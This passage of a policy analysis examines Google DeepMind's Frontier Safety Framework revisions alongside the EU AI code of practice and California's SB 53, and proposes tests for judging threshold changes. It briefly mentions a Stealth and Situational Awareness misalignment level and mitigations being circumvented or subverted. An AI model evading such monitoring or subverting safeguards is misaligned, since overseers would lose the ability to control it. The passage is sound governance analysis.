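- Every update includes a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated".
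- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets unredacted access to the update within five business days of its internal approval.
- The developer has an approved framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

The public is entitled only to a summary of the framework, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Google may therefore have given the AI Office a fuller changelog, with reasons for the changes, that the public has never seen.

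The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that did not yet fully follow the code as acting in good faith. It planned to enforce the rules with fines from 2 August 2026, and a year later for models already on the market, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which it expected to intensify after August 2026.

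### California's duty to justify changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, very likely including Google. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". They must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification".

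The state Senate held its final vote on the bill on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the governor signed it on 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Version 3.0 came out between the final vote and the signing, so version 3.1 was the first version the duty could apply to.

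DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", which leaves room to dispute whether version 3.1's change to the alert rule was material. The new rule lets Google respond to an alert by moving the threshold. If the change was material, Google owed the public a justification by about 17 May 2026, and neither its changelog nor its updated blog post contains one. The rule affects whether an alert leads to more safeguards or to a different alert, so Google would have a weak defence if it argued that the new text only adds something a response plan "may" include.

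### Traces of the laws in the framework

Several passages in versions 3.0 and 3.1 closely match the two legal texts.

| Legal text | Wording in the framework | Version |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: reassess if adequacy or adherence is "materially undermined" | Update early if adequacy or adherence has been "materially undermined" | 3.0 |
| EU code: allow for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | Consider "our mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | 3.0 |
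| EU code: define responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation" | Responsibilities "allocated across all levels of the organization" | 3.1 |
| SB 53: protect weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" | Protect weights from "exfiltration or unauthorized modification" | 3.1 |
| SB 53: explain when models are "substantially modified" | Determine "whether a substantial modification has been made" | 3.1 |
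| SB 53: yearly review, with updates "as appropriate" | "reviewed at least once a year" | 3.1 |

Shared wording does not always show who borrowed from whom. Google commented on drafts of the EU code, and when California's legislators wrote their law, they noted that the major developers already had frameworks. But the shared phrase "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Google DeepMind used it ten weeks after the final code came out.

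The laws also help explain some substantive changes. Signatories must always manage four risks, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI: CBRN threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Version 3.0 added a level for manipulation two months after the code appeared. The misalignment levels in version 3.0 were only illustrative, but the code requires criteria for judging whether each risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 filled this gap with the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL.

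The CBRN TCL may have a similar origin. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If Google DeepMind's cutoff for "severe" harm is well above 50 people, version 3.0 had no level for some attacks that California treats as catastrophic, and a level for "significant but not severe" harm would cover them. Google DeepMind has not confirmed that this was its reason.

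Even the most disputed change in version 3.0, defining misuse levels by expected harm, has a legal parallel. The European Commission's code calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, the two parts of expected harm. But the code also calls for levels that are "measurable", so it doesn't explain why DeepMind removed the only number from the cyber definition.

The dates fit the legal explanation less well than the wording does. Version 3.0 met the two-week condition, since it came out at least 40 days before Gemini 3 Pro, the first leading Gemini model after the EU rules began to apply. Version 3.1 came 106 days after SB 53 took effect, which is late if Google needed the revision to comply. Google may have thought that version 3.0 already covered the essentials, but then it is odd that the law would have prompted another revision.

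A GovAI researcher writing in frontierrisk also saw version 3.1 partly as a compliance document. The researcher found that its clearer process made it easier to see how Google carries out its regulatory duties, and noticed that the text now refers to "Google", the company that signed the EU code, where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind".

### What the laws leave unexplained

Neither law was final when Google DeepMind published version 2.0. The laws also didn't require that version's softer wording on holds, the later removal of the hold, or the new power to move an alert threshold.

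Under the EU code, by contrast, a signatory that can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will soon be unacceptable must act before going further, if necessary by restricting or withholding the release. An alert is meant to provide that foresight. Even if Google deletes the hold from its own framework, it is bound by a similar commitment as long as it remains a signatory.

SB 53 may also have unintentionally encouraged vaguer promises. Once a developer must comply with its framework by law, every specific promise becomes a legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "would". This could explain some of the vagueness in versions 3.0 and 3.1, but not all of it, because Google DeepMind had already started to soften its promises in February 2025.

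Learning from use is a good explanation for several changes. If it is right, each change should address a problem that came up in practice, and some changes should make the rules stricter. Google DeepMind said that version 2.0 drew on its experience with Gemini 2.0. Version 3.0's wider duty to prepare safety cases and version 3.1's use of expert judgement for alerts both followed what the company had already done for Deep Think.

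If Google DeepMind was instead trying to keep its models from falling under the rules, the looser wording should appear mainly in the levels its models were approaching. The record is mixed. Version 3.0 also rewrote levels that had triggered no alert. In April 2026 the company raised the recommended security for the cyber and CBRN levels, and within six months it had a model for which it could not rule out either level.

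These two explanations are hard to separate because they rest on the same evidence. A company can learn from a high test score that its test is badly designed, and the same score can also put a release at risk.

The laws best explain much of the structure of versions 3.0 and 3.1, and learning best explains the earlier rule on safety cases. Self-interest remains a plausible explanation for the changes that no law called for and that Google DeepMind has not explained, especially the removal of the hold and the new alert rule.

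### Why the rules have to change

Google DeepMind wrote its first thresholds in 2024 for models that did not exist yet, so some of the thresholds were bound to be wrong. Keeping a wrong threshold for consistency makes the framework worse.

This is the usual argument for adaptive regulation, in which rule-makers plan from the start to revise a rule as evidence comes in. The experts who led the work on the EU code's safety chapter applied this argument to it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they asked the Commission to present, alongside the code, a mechanism for updating the chapter.

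The code even makes some revisions unavoidable. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define at least one level that the model has not reached. Version 3.1 has only one critical level for cyber and one for CBRN. If Google concludes that Gemini 4 Argon has reached either, it will have to define a higher one. Developers will therefore sometimes have to rewrite their rules just as a model reaches the limit, which is when outsiders have most reason to be suspicious.

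Adding a higher level does no harm if the duties at the old level stay in place. The danger is that the developer treats the old level as out of date and moves its duties up to the new one.

### How revision can weaken a rule

A safety threshold constrains a developer only when a model gets close to it and the developer would rather release the model than wait. If the developer can rewrite the threshold at that point, it is no more constrained than if it had published no threshold and relied on its own judgement at the time.

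Rules can become too lenient even if every correction is honest. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80 (an invented figure), and imperfect experts set a developer's three thresholds at 70, 80 and 90. The thresholds average 80, which is correct.

A model reaches the threshold at 70. The developer investigates, finds correctly that the model is safe, and raises the threshold to 80. Nothing similar happens to the one at 90, because a model that scores 85 doesn't reach it and nobody investigates. The average is now:

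(80 + 80 + 90) / 3 ≈ 83.3

The developer has corrected a real mistake, but its thresholds as a group have become too high. It looks for errors only when a threshold constrains it, so it finds thresholds that are too low and misses those that are too high.

It is better to re-examine every threshold on a fixed schedule, including those that no model has reached, than to rely on accidents to expose the lenient ones, as defenders of revision might suggest. The EU code lists serious incidents and near misses as grounds for reassessing a framework, but waiting for one is a poor way to find an error in a threshold for biological weapons. The yearly review explains little about when Google DeepMind published its revisions, but it is valuable because it can find such errors before something goes wrong.

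Publicity also gives some force to a rule that a company can revise. A company that has to announce and defend each change may decide that a bad one isn't worth the criticism. This works only if outsiders notice the changes, and journalists missed the most important ones in version 3.0.

Keeping a single framework, as Google DeepMind does, helps because the developer must then justify changes to any of its rules under Californian law. If it kept a second document for legal compliance, it might change the rules that really guide its decisions without having to justify the change. The drawback is that a developer may promise less when it has only one document.

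### Five tests for a revision

Outsiders can judge a revision by whether the company compared the old and new rules on the same model, listed every change, gave reasons, applied looser rules only to later models, and let outsiders review the result. The two legal texts cover only some of these criteria.

| Test | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same model under both texts | Not required | Not required |
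| List every change | Changelog, not necessarily public | New text published, no list required |
| Give reasons | Changelog must include them | Justification for material changes |
| Apply looser rules only to later models | No waiting period for updates | No waiting period |
| Have outsiders review the change | AI Office sees it after approval | Not required |

Scoring one model under both the old and new definitions of a threshold shows which way the threshold has moved. The company should give the same evidence to one group of experts and have each of them apply both definitions, in random order. If a different group applied each definition, a difference in scores might come from the experts rather than the definitions.

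If 11 of 15 experts place a model at the alert threshold under the old definition and only 4 do so under the new one, the threshold has probably risen for models of this kind. If all 15 place the model below the threshold under both definitions, the result is little evidence of whether the threshold moved, because the model may be far below it either way. The company should therefore include a few models, or descriptions of hypothetical models, that are close to the threshold.

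A useful list of changes gives the old and new wording and the direction of each change, including deletions and shifts such as "would" to "may". Anyone can compile part of this list by comparing two editions, but only the company can add changes missing from the public text, such as a new score for an alert or a harder set of tests.

When a change is too sensitive to publish in full, SB 53 lets a developer remove details from the documents the law requires, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. The developer must then describe what kind of information it removed and why.

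Google DeepMind could also label each change in its changelog as coming from a law, a test or neither. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an example framework that similarly marks the passages derived from the EU code.

Each change needs its own reason, since a good reason for one can easily distract readers from the lack of a reason for another. Google DeepMind's argument that a model's knowledge may not lead to real harm supports defining levels by harm, but not removing a number, a list of examples or the option of a hold from the same edition. One way to test a reason is to ask whether it would be just as convincing if no model were near the threshold.

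If Google DeepMind loosens a rule, the looser version should apply only to models that the company had not begun testing for dangerous capabilities when it published the new edition. It should judge models it had already tested under both the old and new editions and apply the stricter result. The release date is a bad cutoff because the company may have test results months before a release. Stricter rules can take effect at once.

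This would sometimes make a company apply a rule it knows to be wrong. Leading models have recently come out about three months apart, so the delay would usually last for one model. Google already accepted a similar burden when it took more precautions with Deep Think than the model turned out to need, and it still released the model.

Outside review would help most in answering the question that public dates leave open. Under version 3.1, an updated framework goes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which are all inside Google DeepMind or its parent company. According to frontierrisk, Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, but that review concerns the risk from its models, not changes to the rules.

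Reviewers should see a new edition before it takes effect, along with the unpublished alert scores, and should be free to publish their conclusions. They should also see dated drafts and test logs, so that they could establish which test results Google DeepMind had when it rewrote each threshold.
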